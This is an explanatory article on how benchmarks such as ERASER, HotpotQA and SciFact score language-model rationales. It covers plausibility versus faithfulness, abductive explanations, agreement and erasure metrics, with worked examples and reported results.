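# How benchmarks score the explanations of language models, from highlighted words to evidence sentences

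## Rationales, evidence and abductive reasoning

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. Most benchmarks for language models score only the model's answer, but some also score the reason given with it. The reason may be a few highlighted words from the input, a set of evidence sentences, or a hypothesis in the model's own words. Researchers build these benchmarks to learn whether a model's reasons make sense to people and what the model used to reach its answer, and a model can do well in one respect and badly in the other.

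A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, labels this invented film review positive: "Spielberg's latest runs too long, but the acting is superb and the ending moved me." A highlight meant to explain the label could cover "acting is superb" and "ending moved me", or only the word "Spielberg's".

Each highlight is a *rationale*, a part of the input (words or sentences) offered as the reason for an output. A *human rationale* is one that annotators marked as the reference for scoring. Rationales differ in *granularity*, the size of their units, which may be words, spans, sentences or documents. This review is a single sentence, so a benchmark that works with whole sentences cannot distinguish a highlight on the praise from one on the director's name.

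Most readers would pick the praise as the explanation, so it has high *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Researchers usually measure plausibility as agreement with human rationales. But suppose that nearly all the Spielberg reviews in the classifier's training data were favourable, and that the classifier learned to react to the name. Deleting the name would then turn the output negative, while deleting the praise would leave it positive. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on to produce its output, so only the name is faithful here. The praise is a *convenient rationale*, an explanation that fits the output and would score well even though the model didn't use it to produce that output.

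### Abduction and inference to the best explanation

Working out why the classifier output "positive" is a case of abductive reasoning, or *abduction*, which means inferring a hypothesis because it would best explain an observation. The American philosopher Charles S. Peirce (1839–1914) gave abduction its logical form. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, reproduces his schema. Someone observes a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C "would be a matter of course". So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

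For Peirce, abduction only suggests that something may be the case, while deduction proves that it must be. New information can overturn an abductive conclusion even when every premise was true. But abduction, unlike deduction, can introduce an idea that the premises did not contain.

Peirce described abduction in one place as forming a hypothesis and in another as choosing one. Gilbert Harman emphasized choosing when he introduced *inference to the best explanation* in 1965. On his account, a person accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its competitors do. He included simplicity, plausibility and explanatory scope among the criteria for a better explanation, but did not say exactly what they mean. In Peter Lipton's version (2004), a person first generates a limited set of plausible hypotheses and then selects the best one. Salimi and colleagues adopt these two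 stages as their working definition for language models.

For example, when a browser shows an error message, the generating stage might produce a failed Wi-Fi connection, a crashed website and a mistyped address as possible causes. If other websites load normally, the selecting stage can rule out the Wi-Fi. But if the true cause is missing from the list, even the best candidate is wrong. Someone who explains the film classifier by looking only at words of praise makes this mistake in the generating stage.

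### Explaining the world and explaining the model

Work on language models applies abduction to two kinds of observation. The first is an event in the world, such as the browser's error message, which the model has to explain. In ART, for example, a model looks for the hypothesis that best connects two observations from everyday life. The hypothesis is the model's answer, and it should be judged using general knowledge.

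In other work, the observation is the model's own output, and the rationale is a hypothesis about why the model gave that output. Whether this hypothesis is true depends on the model's computation. General knowledge helps much less here and can mislead. In the example above, knowledge of film reviews points to "superb", which is the wrong explanation.

Reading rationales as abductive hypotheses is an interpretation. The papers behind the best-known rationale benchmarks do not offer it, or present their benchmarks as tests of abduction. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven datasets with human rationales and aims at "rationalized" NLP models. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) describes its subject as explainable hate speech detection. *HOTPOTQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) covers explainable question answering over several documents, and *Fact or Fiction*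 (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the SciFact dataset, covers the verification of scientific claims.

The abductive interpretation fits some benchmarks better than others. Wadden and colleagues define a rationale as a minimal collection of sentences that an expert could reasonably judge to imply the claim. That inference runs from evidence to conclusion, which is closer to deduction than to abduction. The supporting facts in HotpotQA, the sentences needed to reach an answer, have a similar role. ERASER and HateXplain are closer to abduction about the model, because part of their scoring tests whether the highlighted words influenced the model's prediction.

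### Abductive explanations in the formal sense

Explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI outputs understandable, also uses "abduction" in a strict technical sense. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, took an existing definition of abduction from logic and applied it to classifiers. They translate the classifier into a set of logical or numerical constraints, then treat the input's feature values as the hypotheses and the prediction as the observation. An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take.

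Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, states the condition precisely. Let v be the input, c the classifier's prediction for it, and X a set of features. X guarantees the prediction if:

for every possible input x, if x has the same values as v on all the features in X, then the classifier's output for x is c.

X is an abductive explanation if it meets this condition and would stop meeting it on the loss of any one feature.

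Suppose a classifier has three yes-or-no features. Feature 1 is that the review names Spielberg, feature 2 that it praises the acting, and feature 3 that it praises the ending. The classifier outputs "positive" if feature 1 is present, or if features 2 and 3 are both present. Otherwise it outputs "negative". The review above has all three features, so the output is "positive".

| Features held fixed | Can the output still turn negative? | Abductive explanation? |
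|---|---|---|
| {1} | No | Yes |
| {2} | Yes, if 1 and 3 are absent | No |
| {3} | Yes, if 1 and 2 are absent | No |
| {2, 3} | No | Yes |
| {1, 2} | No | No, because feature 2 is superfluous |

The review therefore has two abductive explanations: the director's name and the pair of compliments. Both are minimal, since neither is sufficient if any part is removed, but only the name is the smallest possible. *FAME* (2026), which presents a method for explaining neural networks, uses a three-feature example with the same structure to distinguish "minimal" from "minimum" explanations.

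To find a minimal set, Ignatiev and colleagues start with all the features and try to drop them one by one. At each step a solver, a program that determines whether logical or numerical constraints can be satisfied, checks whether the remaining features still guarantee the prediction. If they do, the dropped feature stays out. With three features, this takes three checks. The resulting explanation depends on the order. Dropping feature 1 first gives {2, 3}, while dropping features 2 and 3 first gives {1}. Finding the smallest explanation is much harder and can take an exponential number of checks.

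The appeal of this approach is its rigour. Marques-Silva complains that popular informal methods can produce an explanation equally consistent with the opposite prediction, such as one that fits both the approval and the refusal of a bank loan. An abductive explanation excludes that by definition. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, applied the approach to sentiment classifiers, on texts of up to 100 words that included film reviews. Their explanations are sets of words, but the guarantee covers only limited changes to the numerical representations of the remaining words, not every possible replacement. Scale is a problem for images too. According to *FAME*, even networks trained for robustness may have provably safe regions of only a few pixels on hard recognition tasks.

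An abductive explanation's guarantee concerns only the mapping from inputs to outputs, a limit that faster solvers would not remove. Two networks that compute the same mapping through different internal steps therefore have the same abductive explanations. Whether such an explanation is faithful depends on whether "what the model relied on" means the mapping or the steps.

### Why plausibility and faithfulness need separate tests

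The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness is older than 2020, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue most directly for keeping the two separate, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They found that many papers did not specify which of the two they were evaluating, and that some confused them. One of their examples is a system with an extra component, trained on explanations written by people, that writes an explanation for each decision. The component learns to produce text that people find convincing, but nothing in the training ensures that this text reflects how the system reached its decision.

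They call the confusion "dangerous" because of what users do with explanations. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. Whether the explanation is faithful then has legal consequences. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, since an odd-looking one would at least give the judge a reason to hesitate.

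Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement of an explanation's quality kept out of faithfulness tests. People cannot see whether an explanation is faithful, and "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". They also exclude human reference answers, because an explanation method has to work on wrong predictions as well as right ones. If the film classifier had called the review negative, the annotators' highlight would still cover the praise, which supports a label the model did not give.

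Measuring whether explanations help users does not show whether they accurately describe how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the system works.

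Tests on the model itself rest on their own assumptions, and Jacovi and Goldberg identify three in the literature. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which would settle the question about mappings and steps in favour of mappings. The second is that a model makes similar predictions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Deletion tests depend on this third assumption. They include DeYoung and colleagues' comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which measure how the model's confidence changes when the rationale is removed and when only the rationale is kept, respectively.

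The three-feature classifier shows how independence can fail. Its output stays positive if we delete either the director's name or both compliments, because whichever remains is enough to guarantee that output. Under a deletion test, neither rationale would appear to matter. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the independence assumption either. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information and somebody can always find an input on which it goes wrong. This seems right, but they leave the question of how to measure the degree to later work.

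### Where human rationales come from

Omar Zaidan, Jason Eisner and Christine Piatko introduced human rationales as a training aid in 2007, in work that Mathew and colleagues summarise. Annotators highlighted a span of text that supported the label they had chosen, and these highlights improved a sentiment classifier that had relatively few training examples. The classifier was a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between categories, and the training procedure penalised settings that disagreed with the highlights. The highlights recorded the annotators' reasoning and did not need to describe the classifier's.

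These early highlights were not always complete, since a few phrases are enough to justify a label. The film reviews in ERASER come from a 2008 paper by Zaidan and Eisner, and the original highlights cover about 7 per cent of the text in the validation reviews. For 50 reviews, DeYoung and colleagues also provide highlights meant to include all the evidence, and these cover about 19 per cent. A model will lose points if it highlights a good phrase that the first annotators skipped.

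Ainur Yessenalina, Yejin Choi and Claire Cardie developed methods for generating rationales automatically in 2010. In 2016, Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola built a model in which one component selects words from the input as the rationale and another predicts the label from those words alone. The two components train together on labeled texts, without needing annotators to highlight rationales. With this design, "rationale" came to mean the model's reason as well as the annotator's.

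DeYoung and colleagues regard such systems as inherently faithful because the predicting component sees only the rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to test this kind of claim before believing it, and the film review suggests why. The selecting component reads the whole text, so it could react to "Spielberg's" and then pass on only "acting is superb". The rationale would accurately record what the predictor saw but omit the word that influenced the system's prediction.

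### Measuring agreement

A plausibility score compares the model's rationale with a human one. Suppose the annotators highlighted six words of the review, "acting is superb" and "ending moved me", and the model highlighted four, "the acting is superb". The two rationales share three words.

- *Precision* is the share of the model's words that the annotators also marked: 3/4, or 0.75.
- *Recall* is the share of the annotators' words that the model found: 3/6, or 0.50.
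- *F1* combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), which here gives 0.60. It is low whenever either of them is low.
- *Exact match* is 1 if the two selections are identical and 0 otherwise. Here it is 0.

If the model had highlighted only "Spielberg's", all four scores would be 0, even if that word had determined the output. Exact match is the strictest score. DeYoung and colleagues avoid it for highlights because one extra word breaks the match but rarely changes the meaning. Yang and colleagues report exact match alongside F1, but their units are whole sentences, so a single extra word cannot break a match.

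These scores treat the human rationale as correct, so it matters whether two people would mark the same thing. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this because it can be high by chance. If two annotators each mark 10 per cent of the sentences at random, they will agree on about 82 per cent, mostly by leaving the same ones unmarked. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

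Suppose two annotators go through 20 sentences. Both mark the same 4, both leave the same 12 unmarked, and each marks 2 that the other does not. They agree on 16 of 20, or 0.80. Each marks 30 per cent of the sentences, so chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is calculated from disagreement instead, as 1 − (observed disagreement/disagreement expected by chance). It can handle more than two annotators and missing labels, which suits crowdsourced work where different people label different items. For the 20 sentences, the observed disagreement is 0.20. Of the annotators' 40 judgements, 12 were "marked", so two drawn at random would differ about 43 per cent of the time. Alpha is therefore about 0.54, close to kappa, as expected with two annotators and no missing labels.

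Agreement scores from different benchmarks may not be directly comparable. DeYoung and colleagues report a kappa of 0.71 for the highlights in film reviews, and Wadden and colleagues report the same value for the rationales in SciFact. But the film score measures word-by-word agreement between individual annotators and a majority vote, while the SciFact score measures sentence-by-sentence agreement using independent re-annotation. The equal scores therefore do not show that film reviewers' reasons and scientific evidence are equally easy to agree on.

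## ERASER: comparing highlights with human ones and erasing them from the input

ERASER (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning) uses agreement scores to measure the plausibility of a model's highlights and erasure scores (comprehensiveness and sufficiency) to measure their faithfulness. Until 2020, researchers working on rationales used different datasets and scores, which made their methods hard to compare. DeYoung and colleagues converted seven existing datasets to one format and proposed a common set of scores. They did not rank models by any single score, and they said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question.

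### Seven datasets

Each item in ERASER has a text, a label and a human rationale for the label. In the table below, a token is a word, number or punctuation mark. The last column gives the share of the training text that annotators marked as rationales.

| Dataset | Task | Tokens per document | Unit of the human rationale | Share marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide from a clinical trial report whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 | Sentences or short passages | 1.3% |
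| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | Passage | 6.6% |
| Movie Reviews | Label a review positive or negative | 774 | Spans | 9.4% |
| FEVER | Decide whether a Wikipedia text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | Sentences | 20.0% |
| MultiRC | Decide whether a proposed answer to a question about a text is true | 303 | Several sentences | 17.4% |
| CoS-E | Choose one of five answers to a common-sense question | 28 | Words or short spans | 26.6% |
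| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | Words | 27.3% |

The longest documents are nearly 300 times the length of the shortest, although the figure for e-SNLI counts the two sentences of a pair as separate documents. Most of ERASER's baselines use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It accepts at most 512 tokens at a time. In some baselines, DeYoung and colleagues could not run BERT on the two datasets with the longest documents, and they concluded that no standard model suited all seven datasets.

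The instructions to annotators affect what counts as a good rationale. In e-SNLI, annotators had to mark at least one word in the first sentence if it entailed the second, and at least one word in each if the two contradicted each other. If the pair was neutral, meaning neither was the case, they could mark words only in the second sentence. A model that highlights the first sentence of a neutral pair therefore loses points, even if it used that sentence.

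Human rationales can also be incomplete, as the early film highlights were, because a few phrases are enough to justify a label. To measure whether models find all the evidence, DeYoung and colleagues paid for complete annotations where the originals were incomplete. Two English speakers annotated all 200 film reviews in the test set, spending about five minutes on each. Medical professionals annotated 125 clinical trial reports, which took 31 minutes and cost $13 per report. Crowdworkers annotated 199 BoolQ articles. DeYoung and colleagues considered the existing rationales for the other four datasets more or less complete.

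That judgement is doubtful for FEVER. In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) do not regard FEVER's rationales as complete. Their work with the dataset relies on the fact that one document may contain several independent reasons for the same label.

### Scoring agreement with people

*Intersection over union* (IOU) is the number of tokens that two spans share, divided by the number that at least one of them covers. Suppose a human marks tokens 10 to 19 and the model marks tokens 12 to 23. The two spans share 8 tokens (12 to 19) and together cover 14 (10 to 23), so the IOU is 8/14, or 0.57. ERASER counts a predicted span as a match if its IOU with any human span is above 0.5, so this is a match.

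The *overlap F1* is the F1 score calculated from these matches, counting each span as one unit. With one human span and one matching prediction, it is 1. If the model had also highlighted tokens 40 to 44, which no human marked, precision would drop to 1/2 and overlap F1 to 0.67.

*Token F1* gives partial credit. In the original example, the model highlighted 12 tokens, and 8 of them are among the 10 that the human highlighted. Precision is 8/12, or 0.67, and recall is 8/10, or 0.80, so token F1 is 0.73.

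The two scores can differ widely. If the model had marked every other token of the human span (10, 12, 14, 16 and 18), each marked token would count as a separate span with an IOU of 1/10, so overlap F1 would be 0. Token F1 would still be 0.67, since precision would be 1 and recall 0.5.

When an explanation method gives every token an importance score instead of selecting a span, ERASER uses the *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC). This metric tracks precision and recall as the threshold drops from the highest score to include more tokens. A method scores 1 if it ranks all the human-marked tokens above the rest. If two of a text's four tokens are marked and the method ranks them first and third, precision is 1 at the first marked token and 2/3 at the second, which gives an area of about 0.83.

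A random ranking of the tokens in a long text has an AUPRC close to the share of tokens that annotators marked. Random rankings score 0.014 on Evidence Inference but 0.594 on the short questions of CoS-E. An AUPRC of 0.5 would therefore be excellent on Evidence Inference but worse than random on CoS-E.

### Scoring by erasure

The erasure scores need no human rationale. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original answer for the input x. Let r be the rationale, and x∖r the input without it. Then:

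comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

Suppose the film classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the full review, 0.55 without the rationale and 0.85 for the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, so removing the highlighted words lowered the model's confidence a lot. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so those words alone produced nearly the same probability as the full review. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

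Both scores follow the answer that the model gave, whether or not it was correct, as Jacovi and Goldberg's criteria require.

Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident in its answer when the rationale was removed, which counts against the rationale. Negative sufficiency means that it was more confident with the rationale alone than with the full input. In an example from *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025), the model gave the words "the greatest family-oriented" a higher probability of being positive than it gave the full sentence, because the rest of the sentence made a positive label less likely.

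Kamp and colleagues therefore interpret sufficiency as a measure of how much influence the omitted words have. They calculated it for human rationales from six datasets, including e-SNLI. The averages were generally positive for BERT and negative for ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size. Both models were tested on the same rationales, so the difference came from how they responded to the missing context.

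Length also affects the scores. A "rationale" that includes the entire text has a sufficiency of 0 and leaves nothing behind when deleted, so it does well on both scores even though it explains nothing. A fair comparison therefore requires highlighting the same amount of text. For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues propose keeping only the highest-scoring tokens, up to the average length of human rationales in each dataset.

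ERASER also proposes averaging over several cutoffs, and uses this average for its main results. It takes the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens in turn and measures the change in probability each time. Suppose that deleting these shares lowers the probability by 0.05, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. The published formula also includes a fall of 0 for deleting no tokens, so average comprehensiveness is 1.30/6, or 0.22. Another method might rank the same words in a worse order and produce falls of 0, 0, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.40. Its average is only 0.11, although deleting half the text has the same effect in both cases. The average gives higher scores to methods that rank the most influential words first.

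The same percentage covers very different numbers of tokens across the seven datasets. In a clinical trial report, the top 1 per cent is about 48 tokens, more than the average length of a marked piece of evidence. In a 16-token sentence, even 5 per cent is less than one token.

### When the evidence appears twice

A deletion test can miss a rationale that the model used, as the three-feature classifier showed. Real documents can cause the same problem. Glockner and colleagues reproduce a FEVER item with the claim that the actress Joan Crawford had four marriages. One sentence in the document says that she married four times. The next says that her first three marriages ended in divorce and the last with her husband's death. Either sentence supports the claim, so deleting one still leaves the other as evidence.

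Suppose a model bases its answer on the first sentence and gives "supported" a probability of 0.95. Without that sentence, it can use the next one instead, and the probability might fall only to 0.94. The rationale's comprehensiveness is then 0.01, as we would expect for an irrelevant sentence. If we delete both sentences, the probability might fall to 0.40, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.55.

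The score correctly shows that the single sentence did not include all the usable evidence. This fits DeYoung and colleagues' description of comprehensiveness as whether the rationale contains all the features needed for the prediction. But the score doesn't show which sentence the model used when it was given the original text.

Sufficiency avoids this problem, since the model would still answer confidently from the first sentence alone. But it would also answer confidently from the second alone, even if it had ignored that sentence in the full document. We therefore can't tell from either score, or from both together, which sentence led to the original answer. Glockner and colleagues avoid having to choose in their own evaluation by accepting either sentence as a correct rationale.

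### Hard selection and soft scoring

ERASER's baselines produce rationales in two ways. In *hard selection*, one component extracts part of the text and a second component predicts the label from the extract alone. In *soft scoring*, the model reads the whole text, and an explanation method gives each token an importance score.

DeYoung and colleagues tested two designs for hard selection. One is the jointly trained system of Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, whose selector can pick any words. Ordinary training adjusts a network through small, continuous changes, so it can't directly train the yes-or-no choice of whether to keep a word. The system instead uses REINFORCE, a trial-and-error method that makes selections more likely if they lead to good predictions. Training also penalises long or scattered selections. DeYoung and colleagues trained one version on labels alone and another on both labels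 and human rationales.

The other design is a pipeline in which an extractor first learns to identify the sentences that humans marked, and a separate predictor then learns to label the extracts. In the *BERT-to-BERT* pipeline, both are BERT models. On the datasets with longer documents, this pipeline bases its prediction on only the sentence that the extractor rates highest.

DeYoung and colleagues treat hard selection as faithful by construction because the predictor sees only the extract. For these models, they therefore reported only task performance and agreement with human highlights, not erasure scores. The guarantee does not extend to the selector, as the Spielberg example showed.

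For soft scoring, they compared three sources of importance scores:

- *Attention* weights are numbers inside the network that determine how much each token's representation contributes to a combined representation of the text. They are available at no extra cost. But by the time the network applies them, each token's representation already contains information from its neighbours, so a large weight on a word need not mean that the word itself mattered.
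- *Gradients* measure how much the output would change in response to a tiny change in a token's numerical representation.
- *LIME*, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of the text with some words missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model that predicts the outputs from the words present, and uses that model's weights as importance scores.

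LIME needs no access to the network's internals, but its simple model only approximates the network. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, note that the word weights may not add up to the network's actual output. A word's weight may also fail to rise when the network relies on that word more.

All three methods give each token its own score. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that such scores cannot represent a connection between tokens. In a fact-checking item, the answer may depend on a name in the claim matching a name in the evidence. Highlighting both names does not show whether the model compared them.

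### Results for hard selection

These are the 2020 results for film reviews and FEVER. Task F1 measures the predicted labels, and the other two scores measure the rationales.

| Model | Films: task F1 | Films: overlap F1 | Films: token F1 | FEVER: task F1 | FEVER: overlap F1 | FEVER: token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint selector, trained with human rationales | 0.914 | 0.124 | 0.285 | 0.719 | 0.218 | 0.234 |
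| Joint selector, trained on labels only | 0.920 | 0.012 | 0.322 | 0.718 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| BERT-to-BERT pipeline | 0.860 | 0.075 | 0.145 | 0.877 | 0.835 | 0.812 |

DeYoung and colleagues did not report a random baseline for hard selection, but the dataset statistics allow rough estimates. FEVER documents have about 12 sentences and 1.5 marked pieces of evidence per claim. A random sentence would match about one time in eight, so the pipeline's overlap F1 of 0.835 is far above chance. For film reviews, a random sentence would have a token F1 of about 0.05, a third of the pipeline's 0.145.

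Most of the gap between 0.835 and 0.075 comes from the difference in units. In FEVER, both the pipeline and the annotators select sentences. In the film reviews, the original annotators marked nearly nine spans per review, averaging about 8 tokens, while a sentence has about 21. A sentence containing one of these spans therefore has an IOU of about 8/21, or 0.38, which is too low to count as a match. The complete annotations have longer spans, but there are about 12 per review, so a pipeline that selects one sentence still misses most of them.

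Glockner and colleagues confirmed that the scoring makes a large difference. They converted the film highlights to whole sentences and compared each prediction only with the most similar human rationale. The BERT-to-BERT pipeline then had a rationale F1 of 0.717. Its score of 0.075 is therefore weak evidence of whether it found relevant sentences.

The joint selector trained on labels alone had the best task score for film reviews, 0.920, but an overlap F1 of 0.012. It may have found words that predict the label but that people would not choose, or it may have picked relevant words in fragments too small to count as matches. Its token F1 was higher, at 0.322, but marking every word of a review would score about the same. If annotators mark 19 per cent of the text, as in the complete annotations, marking every word gives a precision of 0.19, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.32.

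On FEVER, the same selector chose rationales that had no overlap with the human ones, yet it labelled claims about as well as the version trained with human rationales, possibly because the wording of a FEVER claim can give away its label. Across the datasets, DeYoung and colleagues found that training with human rationales often improved agreement with people, but that this agreement was not strongly related to task performance.

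### Results for soft scoring

DeYoung and colleagues included a random baseline for soft scoring, which assigns random importance scores to the tokens and averages the results of ten runs. The table compares it with attention and LIME. Higher is better for both scores, and comprehensiveness is the average over the five cuts.

| Dataset | AUPRC: attention | AUPRC: LIME | AUPRC: random | Compr.: attention | Compr.: LIME | Compr.: random |
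|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.014 | 0.014 | −0.002 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.244 | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
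| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Attention's highlights matched human ones better than LIME's did on five of the seven datasets, but LIME's had higher comprehensiveness on all seven. DeYoung and colleagues took this as support for earlier findings that attention can provide plausible but unfaithful explanations.

Some of these results are close to the random baseline or worse. Attention's highest AUPRC, 0.606 on CoS-E, was barely above random, and its 0.235 on FEVER was slightly below. On CoS-E, LIME agreed with people less than random scores did. Attention clearly beat random scores on comprehensiveness only for film reviews. Attention's sufficiency on e-SNLI was 0.583, worse than the random baseline's 0.487, while LIME's was better, at 0.389.

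Gradients usually scored between the other two methods on comprehensiveness. On film reviews they scored 0.142, and their AUPRC of 0.385 was close to attention's. On Evidence Inference they had the highest comprehensiveness of the three, but it was only 0.046.

Plausibility and erasure scores diverged widely on the two datasets with the longest documents. On Evidence Inference, attention's AUPRC was 36 times the random baseline's, yet deleting the tokens it ranked highest had no measurable effect. The model performed the task poorly, with an F1 of 0.429 on a three-way choice. DeYoung and colleagues found that models with weak task performance tended to have near-random erasure scores. If a model has learned little about the task, there may be no influential words to find.

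LIME has an advantage in this comparison because it chooses words by observing how the output changes when words are removed, which is nearly what the erasure scores measure. LIME's results show that it predicts the effects of deletion well, but they are weaker evidence that it describes how the model processes intact text. Deletion also leaves broken sentences unlike the training data, and how the model handles them can affect both scores.

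### Learning sentence rationales without annotators

Glockner and colleagues wanted hard selection without human rationales or trial-and-error training. Their model splits a document into sentences and pairs each one with the claim or question. Each pair is a candidate, and so is the claim or question alone, in case no sentence is needed. BERT predicts a label for each candidate separately, and the candidate's confidence is its highest raw score for any label.

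Training converts these confidences into weights that add up to 1, then minimises the weighted sum of the candidates' prediction errors. Suppose one sentence leads to an error of 0.1 and another to an error of 2.0. The weighted sum is 1.05 with equal weights and 0.29 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Training therefore raises the model's confidence in sentences that lead to the correct label. At test time, the candidate with the highest confidence provides both the rationale and the answer. The same network selects the rationale and predicts the answer, so the rationale doesn't come from a separate selector whose basis for choosing it is hidden.

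On FEVER, this model had a task F1 of 0.901, compared with 0.902 for an ordinary BERT model that read the full document. Its rationale F1 was 0.797 without any human rationales in training and 0.919 with them. It chose both the correct label and a correct rationale for 72 per cent of claims, or 84 per cent when trained with human rationales.

The method failed on film reviews, where its task F1 was 0.533. Reviews often mix praise and criticism, so an isolated sentence may point to the wrong label, and no single sentence can justify a judgement that depends on the whole text. Training then pushes the model to label a plainly positive sentence negative, or to rely on it less. On validation reviews, the model recognised 93 per cent of the negative ones but only 32 per cent of the positive ones.

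The sentence a model selects doesn't show which parts of the input it used. Glockner and colleagues tested their FEVER model on a test set designed so that the wording of the claim gave no clue to the label, and its task F1 dropped to 0.651. The model had nearly always selected a sentence from the document, but its answers apparently depended heavily on the claim.

MultiRC has a different difficulty, which is that highlights cannot mark missing evidence. Glockner and colleagues deleted all the human rationales from its validation texts and ran their best ordinary BERT model on what remained. It still rejected 82 per cent of the false answers, but accepted only 28 per cent of the true ones. The model seems to have rejected many answers because the text lacked evidence for them.

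### ERASER and large language models

Researchers still use both the datasets and the scores. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) uses the film reviews and e-SNLI, with their human rationales, to evaluate explanations that ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models generated for their own predictions.

In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to classify film reviews through its online interface, which does not give users access to the network's gradients. LIME needs about 5,000 extra runs per prediction by default, so explaining the 200 test reviews in ERASER would take a million runs. SHAP, a related method that estimates each word's average contribution across many combinations of words, needs about 500 per prediction.

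Rawal and colleagues instead collect the model's existing answers and fit a single additive model to predict them from the words in the texts. During fitting, they hide random sets of words, so that each word's score reflects how informative it is when others are unknown. They measured how well these scores agree with human highlights on a scale where random rankings score 0.5 and perfect ones score 1, and their method reached 0.72.

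This is evidence of plausibility only. The method finds words that help predict the classifier's answers, but a word can help predict an answer without influencing it. If critics tend to mention "cinematography" in favourable reviews, the word may predict a positive label even if only the praise around it affects GPT-4.1-nano's answer. Rawal and colleagues add a similar caution to their experiment on court judgments, where "quality" means agreement with law students.

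The erasure scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, are easier to use with open models, which give access to probabilities. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes both among its four tests of token scores on six models. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) used them to study how shrinking a model affects its explanations. They removed up to 16 attention layers from five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and calculated both scores for LIME and a version of SHAP on eight datasets.

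The scores sometimes changed drastically while accuracy did not. Removing one layer from Llama-3 left its accuracy on BoolQ at 82 per cent, but LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.384 to 0.088 and its sufficiency worsened from 0.127 to 0.349. With four layers removed, comprehensiveness was back up at 0.342. Agreement with human highlights was much more stable in these experiments.

Tropeano and colleagues attribute part of such changes to the models' confidence. Suppose two models choose between two labels, and one gives its predicted label a probability of 0.95 while the other gives 0.60. If deleting the rationale lowers both probabilities to 0.50, the comprehensiveness scores are 0.45 and 0.10, although both models now rate the two labels as equally likely. Comparisons between models therefore mix the quality of the explanation with the confidence of the prediction. *Legal Experts Disagree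 With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), which concerns cases before the European Court of Human Rights, normalises both scores, using the model's response to an uninformative input as a baseline.

The amount of text kept can also distort the scores. Some newer tests keep each word with a probability equal to its importance score, instead of deleting a fixed set. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows why this can be unfair. Two methods may rank the words identically, but if their average scores are 0.2 and 0.6, one keeps 20 per cent of the words on average and the other 60 per cent. The method with higher scores may then do better on sufficiency only because the model receives more text. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. In their tests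 on Llama and Mistral models, no method was consistently best on the corrected sufficiency score.

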